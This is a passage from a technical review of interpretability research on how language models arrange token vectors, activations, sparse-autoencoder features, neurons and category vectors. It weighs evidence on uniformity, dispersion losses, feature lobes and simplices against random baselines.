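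Wu and Papyan also ran a comparison that avoids this problem. They trained 21 models with the same architecture, each 768 dimensions wide, and varied only the order of the training data. Differences in uniformity accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' error on new text, and randomly shuffling the values rarely produced such a strong relation (p = 0.0002). Uniformity was therefore correlated with performance even at a fixed width, but these were small two-layer models, and the correlation doesn't establish that uniformity improves performance.

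These measurements are of average activations. In a fully collapsed classifier, the averages would align with the output vectors, but in Wu and Papyan's models they did not consistently do so. Evenly arranged averages are therefore weak evidence about how the output token vectors are arranged, and those vectors need to be measured separately.

### Overlaps that fall with width

Liu, Liu and Gore measured the output token vectors of open models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and calculated the cosine between each pair. The average squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The data were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

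They connect this result to neural scaling laws, the observation that a language model's error falls predictably as the model grows. For evidence, they first use a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. They control how many features the model stores by adjusting the weight decay and leaving the data unchanged.

With strong weight decay, the model stored only about m features, and its error was roughly the total frequency of the features it left out. This error fell as a power of m only if the feature frequencies followed a power law. When Liu, Liu and Gore replaced weight decay with a term that pushed every vector towards length 1, the model stored all the features. Its error then came mainly from interference and fell roughly as 1/m, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. The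 exponent rose above 1 only when a few features were far more frequent than the rest.

For language models, they treat each token as a feature. If the overlaps between token vectors are small, the cross-entropy can be expanded in powers of the overlaps. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel in the first-order term, apart from a small contribution from tokens that share contexts. The part of the error that depends on width then comes mainly from the squared overlaps, so it should also fall as 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore evaluated the four families on four text collections and fitted

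error = C/m^α + constant

with a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The exponents are close to the predicted 1, but wider models usually have more layers too, so the fit cannot separate the effect of the token vectors from that of depth. Liu, Liu and Gore recognise this, but argue that the two contributions should shrink at a similar rate if engineers balance width and depth well. They expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters.

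### The comparison with random directions

The squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m on average. Token vectors normally start with random values, so their average squared cosine already falls in proportion to 1/m before training begins. Finding the same pattern after training therefore does not show that training has arranged the vectors evenly.

The smallest possible average for n vectors is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the value from frame theory that Guo and colleagues used for large toy models. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.000224, compared with 0.000244 for random directions. This difference of about 8% is even smaller in narrower models, falling to about 1.5% for the same number of vectors in 768 dimensions. A noisy plot covering models of many sizes could not reveal such small differences.

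Thomson's energy is even less sensitive to how the vectors are arranged. For two unit vectors with a small cosine c, one over the distance between them is approximately 0.707(1 + c/2 + 3c²/8). No arrangement of n vectors can lower the average of c or c² by more than about 1/n from its value for random directions. The best arrangement of 50,000 charges in 4,096 dimensions therefore has an energy only about 0.002% below that of random directions.

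An arrangement can also reach the smallest average squared cosine without being even. For example, placing twelve identical vectors along each of 4,096 perpendicular directions gives 49,152 vectors that form a tight frame and reach the minimum exactly, although every vector coincides with eleven others. The largest overlap and the spread of the overlaps can distinguish such arrangements from even ones. The table compares the arrangement of repeated vectors with 50,000 random vectors and with an ideal arrangement of 50,000 vectors in which all pairs overlap equally, assuming one exists. All overlaps are absolute values.

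| Measure, in 4,096 dimensions | Random directions | Equal overlaps | Twelve copies of each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared overlap | 0.000244 | 0.000224 | 0.000224 |
| Largest overlap | about 0.096 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of overlaps | 0.0094 | 0 | 0.015 |

The largest overlap is more than six times greater for random directions than for equal overlaps, because some of the 1.25 billion random pairs are unusually close. But the largest overlap depends on a single pair, so two near-duplicate tokens would hide an otherwise even arrangement. The standard deviation uses all the pairs, so one unusual pair affects it less.

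Liu, Liu and Gore made this comparison for their toy models. Among features with vectors longer than 1, the variance of the overlaps was mostly well below the random value when features had similar frequencies, but exceeded it in some models with very unequal frequencies, probably because frequent features took up more room. For the language models, they report the average squares but neither the largest overlap nor the variance, so their results don't show whether real token vectors spread more evenly than chance, as toy features can.

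Tokens that share contexts tend to have similar vectors, so a perfectly even arrangement is unlikely. This clustering would hardly affect the average squared cosine, though. If each of 50,000 tokens had ten close relatives, such as other forms of the same word, at a cosine of 0.5, these pairs would raise the average by only 0.00005, about a fifth of the random value. A model could therefore group thousands of words by meaning and still appear to follow the 1/m law.

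A direction shared by all the token vectors would have a larger effect. If the vectors were otherwise random but had an average cosine of 0.05, their average squared cosine in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.0027, eleven times the random value. The approximate 1/m law suggests that most of the models have no shared component of this size. Such a component would not affect the predictions, because adding the same vector to every output token vector changes all the scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Subtracting the average token vector before measuring the angles would remove any shared component, as Wu and Papyan did for their averages of activations.

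### When activations share a direction

A shared direction matters more for activations, and there it can be very strong. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, measured it through dispersion, which they define as the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs of activations. For N activations rescaled to length 1, the dispersion equals

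(1 − |ū|²) · N/(N − 1)

where ū is the average of the rescaled activations. It therefore depends only on how strongly the activations point in a common direction. Two tight clusters at opposite poles of a sphere have a dispersion of about 1, the same as thousands of random directions. High dispersion does not mean that activations are evenly spaced, but low dispersion does mean that they lie in a narrow cone.

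Li and colleagues ran 100,000 passages of 512 tokens through models from several families and compared the dispersion of the final activations with the models' perplexity. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, is lower when a model predicts text better. Passages with low perplexity had more dispersed activations. This relation was unclear in early layers and stronger in deeper ones, and it arose mainly during training.

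Li and colleagues also examined similar contexts, to check whether better prediction only pushes unrelated texts further apart. They collected 500 groups of 100 contexts, where all contexts in a group were followed by the same ten-token phrase, and tracked a one-billion-parameter model during training. Distances increased both within and between groups as the model improved. The increase within groups is the opposite of the first regularity in neural collapse, in which activations with the same label converge on one point.

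Li and colleagues applied a related measure to output token vectors. For nine models from the Qwen family, they added the average distance between the vectors for digits to the average distance between digits and ordinary words. Ranking the models by this sum gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on a mathematics test. This suggests that training on mathematics separates the tokens used most in mathematics. The result covers only a few chosen tokens in related models, so it does not show that the whole vocabulary is evenly spread.

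*Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares activations at different positions in the same text. In the deepest layers of the smallest GPT-2 model, nearly all the cosines between these activations were close to 1. The paper calls this embedding condensation. The largest GPT-2 model and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed much less condensation, and the same trend appeared in three other model families.

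Repelling charges would spread out much more than vectors with cosines near 1. Random vectors in 768 dimensions would have cosines of around 0.04 in size. Output token vectors can evidently repel each other even when the activations that the model compares with them are strongly aligned. This is possible because only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so activations can share a large component and still lead to different tokens.

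To compare models, Liu, Sun and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine. The correlation is 1 if the cosine increases at every layer and −1 if it decreases at every layer. It measures the direction of the change, not how aligned the activations are, so a model whose activations were nearly parallel throughout could still score low. The average cosine in the last few layers also tended to be lower in larger models, but this trend was weaker.

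Larger models usually have more dimensions, and random vectors in more dimensions have smaller cosines. Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore trained four models with the same number of dimensions and layers, varying only the size of the part of each layer that transforms each vector separately. The larger models again showed less condensation, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference.

Training does not appear to cause condensation. In a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, the correlation was strongest before training, fell as training went on and eventually became negative. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the activations in an idealised transformer gather at a single point as the number of layers grows without limit. Training seems to counteract this tendency, more so in large models than in small ones. Small models trained to imitate a much larger model's outputs condensed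 about as much as other small models.

### Adding repulsion to the training error

If better models have more dispersed vectors, then forcing vectors apart might improve a model. In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed a Coulomb-type penalty called minimum hyperspherical energy, which applies energies such as Thomson's to the weight vectors of the neurons in a layer. They argued that a network would generalise better if its neurons pointed in more diverse directions.

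The follow-up study *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) notes that the minimisers of this energy approach a uniform distribution on the sphere as the number of vectors grows. Random directions are also uniformly distributed, and differ from the minimisers only in how regularly neighbours are spaced. When there are many vectors, random ones already have almost the lowest energy, so a penalty of this kind may help mainly by breaking up clusters and shared directions.

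For language models, Liu, Sun and colleagues added a dispersion loss that makes the activations within each text repel one another at every layer. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between two activations, the loss is

log Σ_{i≠j} exp(−θᵢⱼ/(πτ))

Like Coulomb's force, this repulsion continues beyond 90 degrees, but it follows a different law and stays finite when two vectors coincide. They also tested an alternative that stops at 90 degrees, as the ReLU energy does. They continued the training of four existing models on 200 million tokens and averaged the scores on ten language tests:

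| Model | Standard training | Repulsion up to 90° | Repulsion at all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.95 | 35.42 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 38.55 | 38.74 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.93 | 46.80 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.57 | 55.04 | 55.68 |

Repulsion at all angles improved the averages by 0.7 to 1.5 points over standard training. Repulsion up to 90 degrees achieved 25% to 70% of that gain. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the second penalty no longer pushing vectors apart once they reach a right angle. But the two penalties also have different formulas, and for GPT-2 the difference between their results was not statistically significant.

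The dispersion loss reduced condensation in GPT-2, and it helped more in the later layers, where condensation was worse. Both findings fit the idea that dispersion itself improves performance. But periodically resetting the input token vectors during training raised GPT-2's score to 35.36, which was not significantly different from its score with the dispersion loss, and this complicates the explanation. With the resets, GPT-2 Medium scored lower than it did with standard training.

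Liu, Sun and colleagues then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. The average score across ten tests was 34.84 without the loss and 36.01 with it. Scores rose on six tests and fell on four, including a 3.5-point drop on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The largest gain, 7.4 points, was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The average improvement on the other nine tests was about half a point.

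## How features extracted from language models are arranged

Output token vectors cover only a model's vocabulary, and most features, such as "is written in French", have no token. To estimate the directions of such features, researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. In real models, these directions form clusters and lopsided clouds rather than spreading out evenly, as equal charges that repel each other would. The autoencoder may create some of this structure.

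### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, and so on, most of which are zero. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

The vectors dᵢ are the learned directions, and b is a constant vector. The language model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains on many of its activations. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, describe the typical loss as

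‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero strengths)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few directions for each activation. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use one fewer direction.

Neither term in the loss explicitly includes the angles between directions. The toy models used the same vectors to write features and to read them out, so overlapping directions caused interference. An autoencoder's encoder has separate weights from its decoder. If two directions are only 30 degrees apart, for example, the encoder can read the first along a vector perpendicular to the second, which removes the interference between them. The loss therefore pushes learned directions apart much less than it did in the toy models.

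Researchers hope that the directions an autoencoder learns match the model's own feature directions. They should match if the model represents each feature by one direction, adds the directions together and has few features active at once. But the loss measures only reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, so an autoencoder can achieve a low loss with directions that the model does not use.

### Neighbourhoods and parallelograms

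In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Eight months earlier, Anthropic researchers had done the same for a small one-layer transformer. Li and colleagues note that in both studies, UMAP plots of the learned directions showed neighbourhoods of related features. The related meanings are the informative part, because every direction has a nearest neighbour even in a random arrangement.

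Li and colleagues measured such structure at three scales in Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". If "capital of" corresponds to a single direction, the difference between the vectors for Vienna and Austria should equal the difference between those for Bern and Switzerland. The four points then form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the differences are parallel but not equally long. They calculated the differences between all pairs of learned directions and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, but found mostly noise.

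To find out why, they examined the model's activations in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations. The parallelograms were poor there too, partly because of word length. The largest principal component of the differences mainly reflected how much longer one word's last token was than the other's, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" and "Bern".

Li and colleagues removed such distracting directions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which the differences between paired words vary a lot across relations, such as "capital of" and "plural of", but little within the same relation. After projection onto these directions, the pairs for each relation clustered more tightly, and the parallelograms and trapezoids improved greatly.

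Some of this improvement is built into the method, because discriminant analysis uses the relation labels to choose its directions. When there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, it can separate the pairs perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one. A test on word pairs left out of the analysis would be more convincing. The result is also about activations rather than learned directions.

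Even a perfect parallelogram would provide little evidence about whether features repel each other. If features combine by addition, the vectors a, a + u, a + v and a + u + v form a parallelogram whatever the angle between u and v.

### Features that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that occur in the same documents also have similar directions. They used an autoencoder trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active at a time. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens.

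For each pair of features, they calculated several measures of co-occurrence. The one that best matched the geometry was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, n₀₀ the number in which neither fires, n₁₀ the number in which only the first fires, and n₀₁ the number in which only the second fires. The first feature fires in a₁ blocks and does not fire in a₀, and b₁ and b₀ are the same counts for the second. Unlike a simple count of agreements, phi corrects for how rarely the features fire. Two unrelated features that each fire in 1% of blocks agree in 98% of them, because usually neither fires, but their phi coefficient is 0.

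Li and colleagues then divided the features by co-occurrence alone into groups they called lobes, after the lobes of the brain. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Each lobe occupied its own region on a two-dimensional plot of the learned directions.

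Two tests confirmed the match without relying on the plot. In the first, the researchers also grouped the features by the angles between their directions and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 954 standard deviations above the score for shuffled labels. In the second, a simple classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

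These numbers rule out coincidence, but they do not measure how closely position follows co-occurrence. With so many features, chance agreement varies so little that even a loose match would lie many standard deviations above it. For two lobes of equal size, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06, and for ten lobes to about 0.16.

The lobes also differ from the attraction between correlated features in the toy models, where features interfere only when they are present in the same activation. Two features that fire in the same block of 256 tokens may never fire on the same token, so they need not interfere. Their directions may be close simply because they share a component. If every activation in a passage of code contains an "is code" component, many of the directions learned from code could contain it too.

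### A cloud with a few long axes

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues examined the shape of the whole cloud of learned directions. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix measure how far the cloud extends along each principal component. If the directions formed a tight frame centred on the origin, all the eigenvalues would be equal. In Gemma-2-2b, the 100 largest eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, with the kth largest proportional to k^−α. The table shows the fitted values of α and what they imply for the hundredth eigenvalue, with random directions for comparison.

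| Directions | α | Hundredth eigenvalue as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| layer 0 | 0.24 | 33% |
| layer 12 | 0.47 | 11% |
| layer 24 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions | no power law | about 90% |

The learned directions are therefore spread very unevenly, especially in the middle of the model. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components. However, the eigenvalues of the activations fell much more slowly than those of the learned directions, so compression of the activations cannot fully explain the unevenness. The autoencoder may also learn more directions in some parts of the space than in others.

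They also estimated how clustered the cloud is beyond its overall shape by comparing its entropy with that of a normal distribution with the same covariance. They conclude that the clustering is strong, particularly in the middle layers. Their graph of this measure is harder to interpret because its caption describes lower values in the middle layers, but under their definition stronger clustering should give higher values.

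### Superposition and the positions of features

Clusters and long axes suggest that superposition is not a complete account of a model's activations. In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Mendel argued that the account leaves out where features lie.

Mendel argues that the positions of feature directions carry information beyond which features are present. As a test of understanding, suppose someone has to build a working replacement for a model's activations from our explanation, which describes the features in plain words and states which ones are present in each input. If superposition fully explained the activations, the builder could give the features any nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel claims that the rest of the model would be less able to use a replacement built this way, even if the list of features were perfect. Giving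 the builder the directions as a table of numbers would fix the replacement but wouldn't explain the activations, since nobody understands the table.

As evidence that the positions of features matter, Mendel points to the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the right order, and to the rich structure of UMAP plots, which should look random if positions did not matter. Feature splitting is a third piece of evidence. When researchers train an autoencoder with a longer list of features, one feature is often replaced by several more specific ones, and their positions are closely related to their meanings.

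Correlations in the data may determine the positions of features. Mendel considers a version of this explanation in which the arrangement depends on how strongly each pair of features is correlated and is otherwise random. The toy models that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text support the explanation, since correlations alone produced a circle of months and clusters of related words through constructive interference.

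The reply works less well as an explanation of a whole model. An autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairwise correlations, but its directions in 2,304 dimensions take only 38 million numbers to list. A table of correlations would be longer than the table of directions that Mendel already rejects. It would become an explanation only if a short rule, such as the order of the months, generated many of the correlations. Correlations also do not account for some shapes, such as the circles of numbers in modular addition.

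Mendel considers it quite possible that another theory will replace superposition altogether. In a space where the distance between any two sentences matched their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. A clustering algorithm would find groups for "blue" and "boat", even though only distances define the space. An autoencoder might similarly find convincing features in a language model.

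### Structure that the autoencoder can create

The sparsity term can push learned directions together even if the model's own features are perpendicular. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a topic direction u, such as "is code", and one of several word directions e₁, e₂, and so on. Let all of these have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. An autoencoder could learn u and the word directions separately, and would then need two of them for each activation. It could also learn the combined directions

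(u + eᵢ)/√2

and use only one for each activation. Both solutions reconstruct the activations exactly, but the combined one has a lower loss because it is sparser. Any two combined directions with the same topic have a cosine similarity of 1/2. A researcher would find a tight cluster of code features, although the model had placed its features at right angles.

An autoencoder can give each combination of topic and word its own direction only if it has enough directions, and the researcher chooses how many it has. If any of 10 topics can occur with any of 100 words, representing topics and words separately takes 110 directions, while representing every combination takes 1,000. Feature splitting may therefore reflect the size of the autoencoder and not a hierarchy in the model.

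The spacing between features that vary continuously also depends on how many directions the autoencoder uses. If activations lie along a circle and the autoencoder covers it with k evenly spaced directions, neighbouring directions are 360/k degrees apart. The gap would be 36 degrees with ten directions and 3.6 degrees with a hundred, with no change in the model.

A related effect, feature absorption, occurs when one feature implies another. Suppose that a model represents any animal with a unit vector a and adds a perpendicular unit vector l for lions. An autoencoder that learned a and l would need both features for lions. It can use just one if it instead learns a and (a + l)/√2, and uses the first for every animal except lions and the second for lions. The encoder can keep the first feature off for lions by taking the inner product with a − l, which is 1 for the activation a and 0 for a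 + l. The learned "animal" feature then has an unexplained exception, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the learned "lion" direction, instead of 0.

Clusters that arise in these ways still contain some information about the model. In the first example, every code activation does contain the topic direction u, so the cluster reflects something the activations share. But the comparison with repelling charges is about the angles between the model's own features, not the angles within the cluster.

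Li and colleagues used shuffled labels and random directions as baselines. These show what chance would produce, but not what an autoencoder would produce from a model that had learned nothing. Testing that would require training the same kind of autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. Such a transformer still gives each token its own vector and mixes the vectors of earlier tokens through attention. Passages about the same topic share many words, so their activations could share a component even without training. If similar lobes appeared in the random transformer, the lobes in the trained model would not be evidence of anything it had learned.

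Comparing layers gives weaker evidence that the model contributes to the arrangement. Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions tended to fire in the same blocks of text, and that the tendency was stronger in layer 12 than in layer 0. Both layers were studied with the same documents and the same general kind of autoencoder, so the difference probably comes from the layers in between. But it might only require attention to mix information between tokens.

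### Overlaps between scales of meaning

Researchers can also define directions with words instead of an autoencoder. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) studied 28 scales, such as kind to cruel and foolish to wise, in the input token vectors of Gemma 3 models. For each scale they took ten pairs of antonyms, calculated the difference between the two vectors in each pair, rescaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on the same scales.

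The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. Many pairs of directions were almost perpendicular, but many others had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space of this size typically have cosines below 0.03. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two directions correlated at 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two scales agreed.

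As a result, three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first component ran from bad to good, as it does in human ratings. The second was closer to vividness than to the strength or power that usually appears in surveys, and the third ran roughly from calm to active.

Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether the overlaps affect the model's output. They moved a word's vector along one direction by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms on another scale it associated with the word. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Across pairs of scales, the side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, it averaged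 about 10 percentage points.

Simple geometry predicts this pattern, because adding c times one direction to a vector changes its inner product with a second direction by c times the inner product of the two directions. But the most closely aligned scales are also the most closely related in meaning, so a model's later layers might compute kindness from beauty regardless of the angle between their directions. Comparing scales that are aligned but unrelated in meaning would separate the two explanations.

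Across a whole vocabulary of scales, overlap may be useful information and not just a side effect of crowding. A transformation that makes the cloud of token vectors equally wide in all directions weakened the match with human ratings by about 20%, because it removed some of the vectors' information about meaning.

### Neurons as an alternative

A model's neurons provide another list of directions, with no need for an autoencoder. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly it fires. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs, which superposition seemed to explain. In 2026, several groups again defended interpreting individual neurons.

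*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. It also reports that most neurons have one role that matters much more than any other, though some have unrelated roles.

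*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, also defends using neurons to interpret models. It considers what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers.

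Other researchers dispute how far such results go. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and ended up studying a second trained model instead of the network. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. He also warns, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that neurons may do something together that descriptions of each one do not reveal. If he is right, directions that combine many neurons are still necessary.

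The main consequence of this work for geometry is that neurons are a serious alternative to learned directions. If neurons are as sparse and nearly as easy to interpret, then sparsity and interpretability are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own units, and the angles between its directions are weaker evidence of how the model's features are arranged. The neurons' vectors also have angles between them, which do not depend on λ or on the number of directions the autoencoder learns.

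Neurons' output vectors are also crowded. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so a single neuron can write two opposite vectors. An opposite pair among neuron outputs may therefore come from the architecture, without any repulsion.

Researchers could repeat the lobe and eigenvalue measurements on the neurons' output vectors. If the same structure appeared there, the autoencoder could not be its only cause.

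## Simplices: do categories form regular shapes in language models?

The regular simplex is the lowest-energy arrangement of k equal charges on a sphere in k − 1 dimensions, and image classifiers approach it during neural collapse. If a language model's vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" formed a regular tetrahedron, they would match Thomson's solution for four charges. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that categories form simplices. However, random groups of words also form them.

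### A vector for each category

Park and colleagues define the vector for a category by its effect on the model's output. Adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of mammal words relative to bird words. It also should not affect concepts that can vary freely alongside "animal", such as the language of the text. Park and colleagues call these concepts causally separable.

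If a vector with exactly these effects exists, it has the same inner product with every animal word's output token vector. Otherwise, adding it would favour some animal words over others, such as "cat" over "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, its inner product with every other word's output token vector is zero.

To fix the angles between such vectors, which would otherwise depend on how the space is stretched, Park and colleagues use the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it by whitening the output token vectors:

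g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Here γ(y) is the output vector of token y, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors. Whitening centres the vectors at the origin and rescales them so that they are equally spread in every direction. The result is always a tight frame, although its vectors can have different lengths.

Two predictions follow from these definitions. First, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", since adding "animal" should not make mammals more or less likely relative to other animals. Second, if the model can give k mutually exclusive categories any combination of probabilities, their vectors should form a simplex. For example, if three vectors lay on a line, moving along it to make the third category more likely would also change the odds between the first two, so the three vectors must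 form a triangle.

The proof of the second prediction shows only that the triangle is not flat, not that its sides are equal, as they are in Thomson's solution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any small set of vectors meets the weaker condition.

### Tests with WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the predictions on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and representations with 2,048 dimensions. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector using a form of linear discriminant analysis that finds a direction along which the category's words have high and similar values.

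The researchers first estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Words in the same category therefore share a direction, including words that weren't used to find it. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

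In another test, they added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. The log-odds of an animal word over a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, while those of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by only −0.06 (standard deviation 1.2 across word pairs). Each change is the inner product of the added direction with the difference between two token vectors, so it is the same for every text. The test therefore confirms the geometry of the token vectors but gives little evidence about how the model's earlier layers use it.

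The predicted right angles also appeared. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0. The right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the token vectors without whitening them.

The evidence for simplices consists of plots of a few animal categories. Park and colleagues projected the whole vocabulary onto the space spanned by the vectors for mammals, birds and fish, and onto the space spanned by the differences between four categories. Words from each category gathered near one corner of a triangle or tetrahedron.

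### Why random groups form simplices

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports experiments that used Park and colleagues' code with five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated things. These categories also formed simplices and had the predicted right angles. Animal categories still formed polytopes when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors. The summary for the ICLR conference calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

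A short calculation shows why. Take k perpendicular unit vectors and subtract their average m from each. For two different vectors,

(vᵢ − m) · (vⱼ − m) = 0 − 1/k − 1/k + 1/k = −1/k

The squared length of each new vector is 1 − 1/k, so the cosine between any two is −1/(k − 1), exactly as in a regular simplex. The same cosine results from any k unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are all equal, whatever their common value (other than 1):

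| Four unit vectors | Cosine between each pair | Cosine after subtracting their average |
|---|---|---|
| repelling charges | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| perpendicular vectors | 0 | −1/3 |
| vectors with a shared component | 1/2 | −1/3 |

In the whitened space, the averages of equally large random groups of words form a nearly regular simplex, because they are almost equally long and nearly perpendicular. The average squared length of a token vector is the number of dimensions d, and the average of N randomly chosen token vectors has a squared length of about d/N. In Gemma-2B, two such averages typically have a cosine of only about 0.022.

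If a vocabulary's token vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening turns them into the vertices of an exactly regular simplex, regardless of what the model has learned. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so the effect is only approximate for its vocabulary.

The estimation method can also make the plots look cleaner. As with the parallelograms, discriminant analysis can fit even unrelated words when there are fewer words than dimensions. Park and colleagues plotted the same words they had used to estimate the vectors, so some clustering at the corners was to be expected. Their test on held-out words avoids this problem, but it examines one category at a time, so it does not measure the shape that several categories form.

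### The reply and the published controls

Kiho Park, the study's first author, replied in a comment on the first version of the criticism. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised paper. He also disputed an example in which the vectors for joy and sadness seemed perpendicular, because the plot had used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, not one for joy. When he estimated a vector for joy, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. Joy and sadness can have similar vectors despite being opposites because both are emotions, and some texts make both more likely.

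The published version includes three controls for the right angles. One replaces each parent with a random category, which gives cosines far from 0. Park and colleagues conclude that high dimensionality alone cannot explain their result. But if a child's vector c and a random category's vector r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also argues that this comparison is largely trivial, because it mainly shows that r is not zero.

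A second control shuffled the token vectors but kept the word lists, and the right angles remained. Park and colleagues explain that this happens because every word in a child category is also in the parent category. For random token vectors, the inner product of the child's average with the parent's average is about d/N, where d is the dimension of the vectors and N is the number of words in the parent. The squared length of the parent's average is also about d/N, so the difference between the two averages is nearly perpendicular to the parent's average.

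The third control breaks this overlap by estimating each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The shuffled vectors then had cosines of around −0.2, while those for the original vectors stayed close to 0. For shuffled vectors, the inner product of child and parent stays at about d/N, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N). If the parent has two to three times as many words as the child, the cosine should therefore be between −0.24 and −0.19.

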